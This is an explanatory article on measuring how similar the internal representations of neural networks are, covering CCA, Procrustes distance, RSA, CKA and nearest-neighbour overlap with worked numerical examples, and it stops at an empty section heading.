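# Measuring how alike the representations of different neural networks are, and locating the layers that carry particular information

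## What is being compared, and what it means to locate information

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the network's input or the previous layer's list. The list that a given input produces at a given layer is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, measure how similar the representations of two networks are and try to find which layer holds a particular piece of information, such as the language of a sentence. They call agreement between representations "representational alignment", or simply "alignment". Here, the word does not refer to whether an AI system shares human values.

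### From text to activations

Much of the work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions, and the MLP layer works on each position separately.

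Neither layer replaces the vector that comes in. Each adds its own output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Every token position has one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number per vocabulary entry. A softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

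The residual stream after layer 20 is the original embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. The stream is also the only channel through which the model's components pass information across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition for standard transformers. This is why "the representation at layer 20" usually means the residual stream after block 20, though representations can be recorded at other points.

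### Two tables with matching rows

To compare two models, a researcher picks a set of inputs, runs all of them through both models and records the activations at one layer of each. Stacking the vectors gives one activation matrix per model, with a row for each input and a column for each activation dimension. In the notation of Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field's measures, the matrices are $R \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D}$ and $R' \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D'}$. The number of inputs $N$ is the same in both, and the widths $D$ and $D'$ need not be. Five hundred sentences run through a model 2,048 dimensions wide and another 4,096 wide give tables of 500 × 2,048 and 500 × 4,096. Row 37 belongs to the same sentence in both tables. Column 37 in one has no counterpart in the other. (The same procedure works for two layers of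 a single model.)

Subtracting one table from the other is impossible when the widths differ, and can mislead even when they are equal. The simplest reason, given by Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, is that the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Suppose a layer of two neurons gives three inputs the activations (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). A second network is identical except that the two neurons are listed in the opposite order, so its activations are (0, 3), (1, 0) and (1, 3). Both networks compute the same output from every input. Yet the difference between the tables has a size (the square root of the summed squares) of about 5.3, which is larger than the size of either table, about 4.5. The distances between the three inputs' activations are the same in both networks: √10, 1 and 3.

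Reordering neurons is an example of a functional symmetry, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines as a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every possible input. Rotation is another example, and it matters more for transformers. Suppose a block computes $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step, and $Q$ is a rotation matrix, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. We can replace $x$ by $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinear step, because $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, and the new output weights restore it, so the block outputs $QF(x)$. Adding this to the stream gives $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, which is the old stream rotated, and the next block's weights can be adjusted in the same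 way. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out this argument, notes that LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, is an exception because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction. *QuaRot* (2024) credits the general theorem to Ashkboos and colleagues.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this by training a transformer with a normalisation step that lacks the LayerNorm problem, then multiplying every weight matrix by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss, about 3.02 nats at baseline, changed by far less than it does between two random seeds. Training may still favour particular axes, even though rotating them is harmless. In their 200-million-parameter baseline, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates, whereas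 a random choice of axes would have spread those values out. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a training algorithm that normalises each coordinate separately. The finding is in tension with the claim in McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) that independently trained transformers differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. McCann's paper is a single-author preprint, and the largest model named in its title is the small Pythia-70m. On either account, anyone comparing two models has to allow for a rotation between them.

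Rescaling neurons is more troublesome than permutation or rotation because it changes the distances between the representations of inputs. A ReLU neuron passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out how far representations can change in networks with one hidden layer while the output stays the same. One can do this by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding new ones whose effects on the output cancel or are zero. The table of pairwise similarities between inputs is a sum with one term per neuron, so each of these changes alters it. In small ReLU networks solving XOR (output one when exactly one of two inputs is on), the researchers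 found pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, and pairs that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. The freedom to alter the table grows with the number of surplus neurons. Under certain conditions, selecting the version of the network with the smallest weights removes this freedom, but the proofs cover only one hidden layer, far fewer than a deep transformer has.

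### What a score ignores

Invariance is the standard remedy. A score is invariant to a kind of change if applying that change to either activation matrix doesn't alter the score. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of change that researchers commonly consider.

| Change to the activation matrix | What it does | What it preserves between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the columns | distances and angles |
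| Orthogonal transformation | rotates or reflects the axes | distances and angles |
| Isotropic scaling | multiplies every entry by one positive number | angles |
| Translation | adds the same vector to every row | distances |
| Invertible linear transformation | stretches and shears the axes, reversibly | neither, in general |
| Affine transformation | combines an invertible linear map with a translation | neither, in general |

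Researchers disagree about how much a similarity score should ignore. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for ignoring every invertible linear transformation, because the next linear layer could undo it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a score with that invariance gives the same result for every full-rank activation matrix, however different the networks. They also objected that training is sensitive to such transformations, and that the relative scale of different directions carries information, since networks that start from different random weights end up with similar dominant directions of variation. They recommended ignoring only rotations, reflections and overall scale.

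A score that follows the recommendation treats the rescaled ReLU neurons as different, even though the function is identical. Rescaling of individual neurons can't simply be added to the list, because a score that is unchanged by both rotations and separate rescaling of each axis is unchanged by all invertible linear maps, and the theorem applies again.

### Scores, distances and metrics

A similarity score is a number that goes up as two representations agree more. A distance goes down, and is zero when they match. A metric is a distance that meets three further conditions, which Williams and colleagues state for representations:

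- $d(X, Y) = 0$ exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are equivalent, that is, when they differ only by a change that the metric is built to ignore;
- $d(X, Y) = d(Y, X)$;
- $d(X, Y) \le d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)$, the triangle inequality.

Linear regression fails the second condition because the share of variance in model A's activations that model B's can predict generally differs from the share in the other direction. A rich representation may predict a poor one much better than the reverse. Three well-known scores are symmetric but can break the triangle inequality. They are CCA (canonical correlation analysis), which finds the most correlated pairs of linear projections; RSA (representational similarity analysis), which correlates the distances between inputs in the two representations; and CKA (centered kernel alignment), which compares pairwise similarities after centring and normalising them. Under these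 scores, two networks can each be close to a third but far from each other. This hardly matters when asking whether A resembles B more than C does, but it can matter when clustering hundreds of networks, because the algorithm relies on networks that are close to a third being fairly close to each other.

Williams and colleagues fix the fault by minimising the gap between the two matrices over a suitable group of rotations, reflections or permutations. One resulting measure is Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection. In *Mind over metrics*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, Williams distinguishes what asymmetric and symmetric scores measure. A high regression score, which is asymmetric, means that one system holds the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score, which is symmetric, means that the two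 organise that information in the same way.

### Two senses of "where"

Information can be at a layer in two senses. In the first, it can be read from that layer's activations. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from those activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes linear probing as a common technique for finding out whether the residual stream encodes a given piece of information. In the second sense, information is at a layer if changing the activations there changes the model's output. The usual test is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output.

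A network's activations can contain readable information that the network doesn't use. Elhage and colleagues (2021) observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A property that layer 5 computes may therefore remain readable at layer 30, long after the last layer that uses it. The surplus neurons that Theiss and colleagues describe are a clearer example, because a neuron with outgoing weights of zero can carry a readable feature even though changing its activation cannot affect the output.

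### Choices made before any score exists

Four decisions come before the arithmetic, and some of them move the result by more than a factor of two.

The measured similarity between two models can depend on which tokens the activations are averaged over. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the language model Qwen3-14B with the vision model DINOv2 on 1,024 pairs of captions and images. They asked the language model to imagine the scene in each caption, let it write 128 tokens, and took the final-layer activations. For the same captions, similarity to the image representations on a version of CKA was 0.410 when they averaged over the generated tokens and 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt tokens.

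That experiment also involves the second choice, how to reduce many tokens to one row, which is called pooling. The common options are to take the last token or to average, and no single rule suits every property. For generated text, Wang and colleagues got a higher score from the average than from any single token. For prompts, averaging did no better than the best tokens near the end, probably because a token in these models has no access to what follows it, so the early ones reflect only part of the input. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a larger gap, in favor of the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement between the best layer's representations and emotion labels was 0.171 with the last token and 0.045 with an average over the text. Averaging also discards word order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds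 that sentences with the same syntactic structure are less similar at every depth when their token vectors are averaged than when they are joined end to end.

The third choice is where to record within a layer. One can record the whole residual stream or only what the attention layer or the MLP has just added to it, a distinction the knowledge-conflicts paper makes. The residual stream contains contributions from every earlier layer, so a property readable in it at layer 12 may have originated earlier.

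The last consideration is preprocessing, especially centring, which subtracts each column's mean. Klabunde and colleagues point out that centring commits the researcher to treating translations as irrelevant. Williams notes in The Transmitter that RSA and CKA become formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. Wang and colleagues also clip extreme values at the 95th percentile and scale each vector to length one. Clipping acts on individual coordinates, so its effect depends on the axes, even when the score applied afterwards ignores rotation. If a method needs matrices of equal width, researchers either pad the narrower one with columns of zeros or drop the least informative directions of the wider one.

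### A short history

Neuroscientists faced the problem first, because the neurons in one brain don't correspond one-to-one with those in another. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in 2008, and others used it to compare brain regions, individuals and species. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues applied CCA to deep networks, after discarding the directions in which activations vary least. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA, adapting an older statistic to neural networks. They showed that it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, where the CCA-based scores failed. CKA has since become the default in machine learning, though Williams cites a review that counts well over 30 methods. In 2024 Huh and colleagues used such measurements to support the broader claim that different models are converging on a shared representation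 of the world as they become more capable.

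## Scores computed from linear maps and pairwise similarities

The columns of two activation matrices don't correspond, so a score can't compare them column by column. Linear predictivity, CCA and Procrustes distance fit a linear map from one matrix to the other and measure how good the fit is. RSA and CKA instead compute how similar each pair of inputs is within each model. This gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every input, which can be compared entry by entry.

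A small example can be worked by hand for all of them. Four inputs have these activations in two models, each two neurons wide:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

In both models the first neuron separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, and the second separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. The models differ only in emphasis. The first neuron carries 80% of the variance in A and 20% in B. (Four inputs are enough for the arithmetic, but real comparisons need many more, because too few inputs relative to the width inflate the scores.)

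Call the activation matrices $X$ for A and $Y$ for B. Every column already has a mean of zero, which the formulas below assume. Most of the calculations need only three products:

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The size of a matrix, written $\|X\|$, is the square root of its summed squared entries. Here $\|X\|^2 = \|Y\|^2 = 20$.

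### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in one model's activations that a linear regression on the other model's activations explains. To predict A from B, one fits each column of $X$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$, adds up the squared errors and divides by the total variance of $X$. Kornblith and colleagues write it as

$$R^2_{B \to A} = 1 - \frac{\min_W \|X - YW\|^2}{\|X\|^2} = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X\|^2}, \qquad Q_Y = Y(Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}$$

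The columns of $Q_Y$ are perpendicular, have length one and span the same space as the columns of $Y$, so the second form measures how much of $X$ lies in that space. In the example, A's first column is twice B's and its second column is half of B's, so the regression fits perfectly and the score is 1 in both directions.

The asymmetry appears with a third model, C, that has a single neuron with activations 2, 2, −2 and −2. A predicts C perfectly. When C predicts A, it captures the first column but none of the second, so the score is 16/20 = 0.8. When C predicts B, the score is only 4/20 = 0.2, although A and B contain exactly the same information up to a linear map. The score therefore depends on what information the predictor lacks and how much of the target's variance depends on that information. An invertible linear change to the predictor's activations doesn't affect the score, because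 the regression weights compensate for it, but the same change to the target's activations can alter the score a great deal.

The score lies between 0 and 1 on the inputs used to fit the regression, but it can be negative on new inputs because a bad regression can do worse than predicting the mean.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA treats the two models alike. It finds a weighted sum of A's columns and a weighted sum of B's columns whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower model has no directions left. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

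$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \text{corr}(Xa_i,\, Yb_i)$$

where $Xa_i$ must be uncorrelated with all earlier $Xa_j$, and $Yb_i$ with all earlier $Yb_j$. The usual summary is the mean, $\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i$, where $p$ is the width of the narrower model. Some papers average the squares.

Nobody has to search for the pairs one at a time. One whitens each matrix, which means transforming it so that its columns are uncorrelated and have length one, and multiplies the transpose of one whitened matrix by the other. The singular values of the product (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) are the canonical correlations. In the example, whitening divides A's columns by their lengths, 4 and 2, and B's columns by 2 and 4. Both matrices become

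$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The product is the identity matrix, both singular values are 1, and so is the mean.

Whitening removes what distinguished the two models. It also gives a direction with a millionth of the largest direction's variance equal weight in the mean, which is a problem if the small directions are mostly noise. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued that in trained networks they often are. Their method, singular vector CCA, keeps the directions of largest variance in each matrix, enough to account for 99% of the total, then runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. They had some evidence that few directions matter. When they restricted the output of a 512-neuron layer in an image classifier to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512. Subspaces made of randomly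 chosen neurons, or of the most active ones, needed far more dimensions to reach similar accuracy.

SVCCA can depend heavily on the cutoff. In the example, a 99% cutoff keeps both directions of each model, and SVCCA is 1. An 80% cutoff keeps only the first neuron of A and the second neuron of B, which are uncorrelated, so SVCCA is 0. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows why SVCCA lacks CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. Such a map can change which directions the cutoff keeps.

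Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed in 2018, keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction of A, with one value per input, and $x_j$ is A's $j$-th column. A direction that accounts for more of A's raw activations gets more weight. The weights come only from A, so swapping the models can change the result. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the inner products in this formula gives linear predictivity exactly, so PWCCA is closely related to regression. In the example, the weights are 4 and 2, but both correlations are 1, so their weighted mean is also 1.

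### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance permits only rotations and reflections, so it can't stretch A's rectangle of points into B's. It is the smallest mismatch that remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|X - YQ\|, \qquad d^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$, the sum of the singular values. The best rotation comes straight from the singular value decomposition: if $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, then $Q = VU^\top$. Williams and colleagues attribute this solution to Schönemann. If one divides each matrix by its size beforehand, the distance depends on a single number between 0 and 1, the Procrustes similarity:

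$$s = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}, \qquad d^2 = 2 - 2s$$

In the example, $X^\top Y$ has singular values 8 and 8, so $s = 16/20 = 0.8$.

The squared mismatch is smallest, at 8, with no rotation. A quarter turn would lay one rectangle exactly on top of the other, but it would put every input on a corner that belongs to a different input, raising the squared mismatch to 40. Like every score here, Procrustes distance compares matched rows, so two clouds of points with the same outline can still have a large distance between them.

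Published Procrustes distances are not always on the same scale. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, divide each matrix by its size and report the squared distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Williams and colleagues' "size-and-shape" version skips the division, so two models count as different if one has larger activations, even if the arrangement is the same. In the example, the squared distance is 0.4 with the division and 8 without it.

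### RSA

RSA never looks for a map. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each model, writes the distances as a list, and correlates the two lists. With Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order, the example gives:

| Pairs of inputs | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
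| 1–3 and 2–4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 4.47 | 5.5 | 4.47 | 5.5 |

Tied pairs share the average of their ranks. The mean rank is 3.5, so the deviations from it, reading down the table, are −2, 0 and 2 in A, and 0, −2 and 2 in B. Each row stands for two pairs, so the products of the deviations add up to 8 and the squared deviations add up to 16 in each model. The correlation is 8/16 = 0.5. The same two pairs of inputs are farthest apart in both models, but the other four pairs are ranked differently.

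RSA is a family of scores. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues separates an inner function, which compares inputs within each model, from an outer function, which compares the two resulting lists. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used Pearson correlation as the inner function and Spearman correlation as the outer one, and also suggested Euclidean distance for the inner. Replacing Spearman with Pearson correlation in the example, with the same distances, changes the result from 0.5 to −0.16, so an RSA score is nearly impossible to interpret unless both functions are reported.

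### Linear CKA

CKA uses dot products where RSA usually uses distances. One computes the table of dot products between inputs for each model, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, and centres each table so that its rows and columns sum to zero. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L\rangle}{\|\bar K\|\,\|\bar L\|}, \qquad \bar K = HKH,\quad \bar L = HLH,\quad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

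where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why some kinds of fine-tuning make models forget less, still defines CKA in this way. The numerator is, up to a constant, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians designed in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Dividing by the sizes removes any dependence on overall scale. Statisticians had also known the linear version under another name, the RV coefficient.

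In the example, the dot products of input 1 with the four inputs are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in model A, and 5, −3, 3 and −5 in model B. The products of matching entries sum to 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, and the squares sum to 68 in each model. The other three rows give the same totals, so CKA is 128/272 = 8/17, or about 0.47.

There is a second route to the same number. Kornblith and colleagues point out that for centred matrices $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle = \|Y^\top X\|^2$, which makes linear CKA equal to

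$$\frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|} = \frac{64+64}{\sqrt{272}\,\sqrt{272}} = \frac{8}{17}$$

The left-hand side of the identity compares similarities between inputs, and the right-hand side compares neurons. The right-hand side takes less computation when there are more inputs than neurons. The identity also shows that methods based on maps and methods based on pairwise similarities are more closely related than they look, because CKA depends on the sum of the squared singular values of $X^\top Y$, and Procrustes similarity depends on the sum of the singular values themselves.

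### Why the results run from 1 to 0.47

| Score | Changes to the activations that leave it the same | What a score of 1 means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | any invertible linear map of the predictor; rotation, reflection and uniform scaling of the target | the target is an exact linear function of the predictor | 1 |
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map of either model | the narrower model is an exact linear function of the wider one | 1 |
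| SVCCA, 99% cutoff | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | the same, for the directions that survive the cut | 1 |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling | every direction with any weight has a perfect match | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | one model is a rotated or reflected, rescaled copy of the other | 0.8 |
| Spearman RSA on Euclidean distances | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, and anything else that keeps the distances in the same order | both models rank all pairs of inputs alike from nearest to farthest | 0.5 |
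| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | one model is a rotated or reflected, rescaled copy of the other | 0.47 |

(Centring makes all of them indifferent to translation as well; distances don't need it.)

Procrustes similarity and CKA ignore the same changes and reach 1 under the same conditions, yet they give 0.8 and 0.47 for the same data. Invariance therefore can't explain all of the spread between scores, and the rest comes from how heavily each score weights a direction's variance. In the example, the two models share the same pair of directions, and the lengths of the columns along them are (4, 2) in A and (2, 4) in B. Procrustes similarity is the cosine of the angle between these two lists, 16/20. CKA is the cosine after squaring every entry, which enlarges the difference between the lists. They become (16, 4) and (4, 16), and the cosine is 128/272. Mean CCA is the cosine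 after whitening, which removes the difference by setting every entry to one. Spearman RSA doesn't fit this pattern because it uses only the order of values, not their magnitudes.

The general formula shows the same thing for models whose directions don't line up. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal component of A, written as a list of values across the inputs and scaled to length one, and let $\lambda_i$ be its variance (strictly, its sum of squares). Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for B. Then

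$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}, \qquad \text{mean squared CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$$

CKA and CCA both add up the squared overlaps between A's directions and B's. CCA counts every squared overlap equally, whereas CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two directions. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another in both models, agreement on it counts 10,000 times as much towards CKA. The extreme coordinates that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in residual streams could therefore dominate a CKA score between two language models.

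Ding and colleagues measured how much CKA can miss by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, one after another, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the change at about 85% and PWCCA at about 55%. The test favours PWCCA less than these numbers suggest, because the baseline between seeds differs for each score, and a score that is sensitive to every change is also sensitive to the seed, which raises its threshold.

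The right score depends on the question. CCA's score of 1 is appropriate for asking whether a linear probe could read the same properties from A and B, because it could. But the two models place different inputs close together, and CCA misses that difference. Experiments are needed to determine which scores track other kinds of difference, and *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) attempts this for 24 measures.

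### When RSA and CKA coincide

The RSA and CKA values in the example, 0.5 and 0.47, are close by coincidence, since RSA uses ranks there and CKA doesn't. The equivalence that Williams mentions in The Transmitter applies to a different version of RSA. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) states it for squared Euclidean distances as the inner function and the cosine as the outer one, with both distance tables centred.

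The algebra is short. The squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

The first term is constant along row $i$, and the second is constant down column $j$. Centring subtracts the row and column means, which removes both terms and leaves $HDH = -2HKH$. The factor of −2 appears for both models, so it cancels in the cosine.

In the example, the squared distances from input 1 to the four inputs are 0, 4, 16 and 20 in A, and 0, 16, 4 and 20 in B. Without centring, the cosine between the two sets of distances is 528/672, or about 0.79. Centring subtracts 10 from every entry, which gives −10, −6, 6 and 10 in A, and −10, 6, −6 and 10 in B. These are the dot products from the CKA calculation multiplied by −2, so the cosine is again 8/17.

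The gap between 0.79 and 0.47 arises because distances are never negative. Two lists of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction whatever they describe, so an uncentred cosine starts well above zero. Williams gives an example with three inputs for which linear CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about 1/3, which he notes is the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. In one such arrangement, the inputs lie on a line at 0, 1 and −1 in one model, and at 2, −1 and −1 in the other. He doesn't recommend that everyone centre, and calls for more research on whether it is desirable. The equivalence doesn't extend to the Spearman version, which he leaves aside as hard to analyse.

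### What a nonlinear kernel changes

The dot product in CKA can be replaced by another measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. The common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i,x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly. Williams shows that CKA with this kernel is again a centred RSA, with $2 - 2k$ in place of the squared distance. That quantity rises with distance but levels off at 2, so beyond a certain point all inputs count as equally far apart. Small distances then decide the score.

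The bandwidth can also determine the score. In the example, the median distance between inputs is 4 in both models. With $\sigma$ equal to the median, RBF CKA is 0.48, almost the same as linear CKA. At half the median it is 0.60, and at a quarter of the median it is 0.97. The score rises even though the models haven't become more alike, because with a narrow enough kernel, any model that keeps its inputs apart makes each input similar only to itself, and both similarity matrices approach the identity matrix.

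Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance, which also keeps the score independent of overall scale. They found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear kernel by default.

### From scores to true distances

Turning a similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1 can break the triangle inequality. If a model D places the four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), its linear CKA is 0.857 with both A and B. D is then at distance 0.143 from each of them, but the distance between A and B is 0.529, which is more than the 0.285 total distance through D.

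Williams and colleagues fix this by taking the arccosine of CKA. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two long vectors, and angles obey the triangle inequality, as distances along the surface of a globe do. The angle is 31.0° between A and D, 31.0° between D and B, and 61.9° between A and B. Apart from rounding, the first two add up to the third, so D lies exactly on the shortest path from A to B. Taking the arccosine never changes which of two models is closer to a third.

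Their remedy for scores based on maps, already mentioned, is the family of generalised shape metrics:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{T \in G}\|X - YT\|$$

This is a true distance if the permitted maps $G$ form a group and preserve distances. In a group, every map has an inverse in $G$, and any two maps combine into another map in $G$. Inverses give symmetry, because the map that aligns B to A can be reversed to align A to B with the same error. Combining maps gives the triangle inequality, because aligning B to D and then D to A is one permitted way of aligning B to A, so the error of the best direct alignment can't exceed the sum of the errors of the two steps. Regression fails both conditions because its maps can flatten a dimension, as happens when A predicts C, and such a map has no inverse and doesn't preserve distances.

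Permutations satisfy the conditions, as do the rotations and reflections of Procrustes distance, and they yield a stricter distance that matches neurons one to one. CCA also fits because it is equivalent to whitening both matrices and then solving the Procrustes problem, so the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation is also a true distance. Partial whitening gives a continuum between CCA and Procrustes, controlled by a parameter $\alpha$ that runs from 0 for CCA to 1 for Procrustes. In the example, the similarity falls from 1 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.88 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.8 at $\alpha = 1$. Intermediate values are useful because full whitening is unstable when some directions have almost no variance.

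How often the triangle inequality fails depends on the data. Using 1 minus the Procrustes similarity, Williams and colleagues found violations in 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, but in 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks, compared at their first layer. Spearman RSA violated the inequality for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. Although violations were rare in the brain data, hierarchical clustering of the regions produced a noticeably different tree with the true distance than with 1 minus the similarity.

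Even a true distance can measure the wrong thing, and Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, object that CKA, RSA, CCA and Procrustes all compare positions in the surrounding activation space. Suppose one network lays its inputs out on a flat sheet and another rolls the same sheet up. Distances along the sheet are unchanged, but Procrustes and CKA give a large difference. Their alternative compares how strongly each network stretches small changes to the input, in every direction and at many inputs. It separated networks that had learned new features from networks whose features had barely moved during training. The common scores gave these two kinds of network high similarity. They were testing their own method, and applying it to a large language model assumes that the inputs lie on something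 like a smooth sheet. A less ambitious remedy is to ignore long distances and compare only which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

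## Scores computed from nearest neighbours and matched features

Neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are close to each other, and ignores how far apart they are. For each input, one lists the $k$ nearest inputs in model A and the $k$ nearest in model B, then counts the inputs that appear on both lists. The score, mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap or mKNN for short, is the average share:

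$$\text{mKNN}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

In the four-point example, A's closest pairs are 1–2 and 3–4, and B's are 1–3 and 2–4. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with $k = 1$ the overlap is 0, although mean CCA is 1. CCA is unaffected by the linear map that turns A into B, but that map changes which inputs are close.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the score stays the same under any change that preserves each input's set of $k$ nearest neighbours. Rotation, uniform scaling and moving two distant clusters farther apart all preserve these sets. When inputs are equally near, a rule must decide which count as neighbours, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) fixes one in advance. In the square model D, every input has two equally near neighbours. If ties go to the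 lower-numbered input, D's overlap is 0.5 with A and 0.5 with B.

### The choice of k

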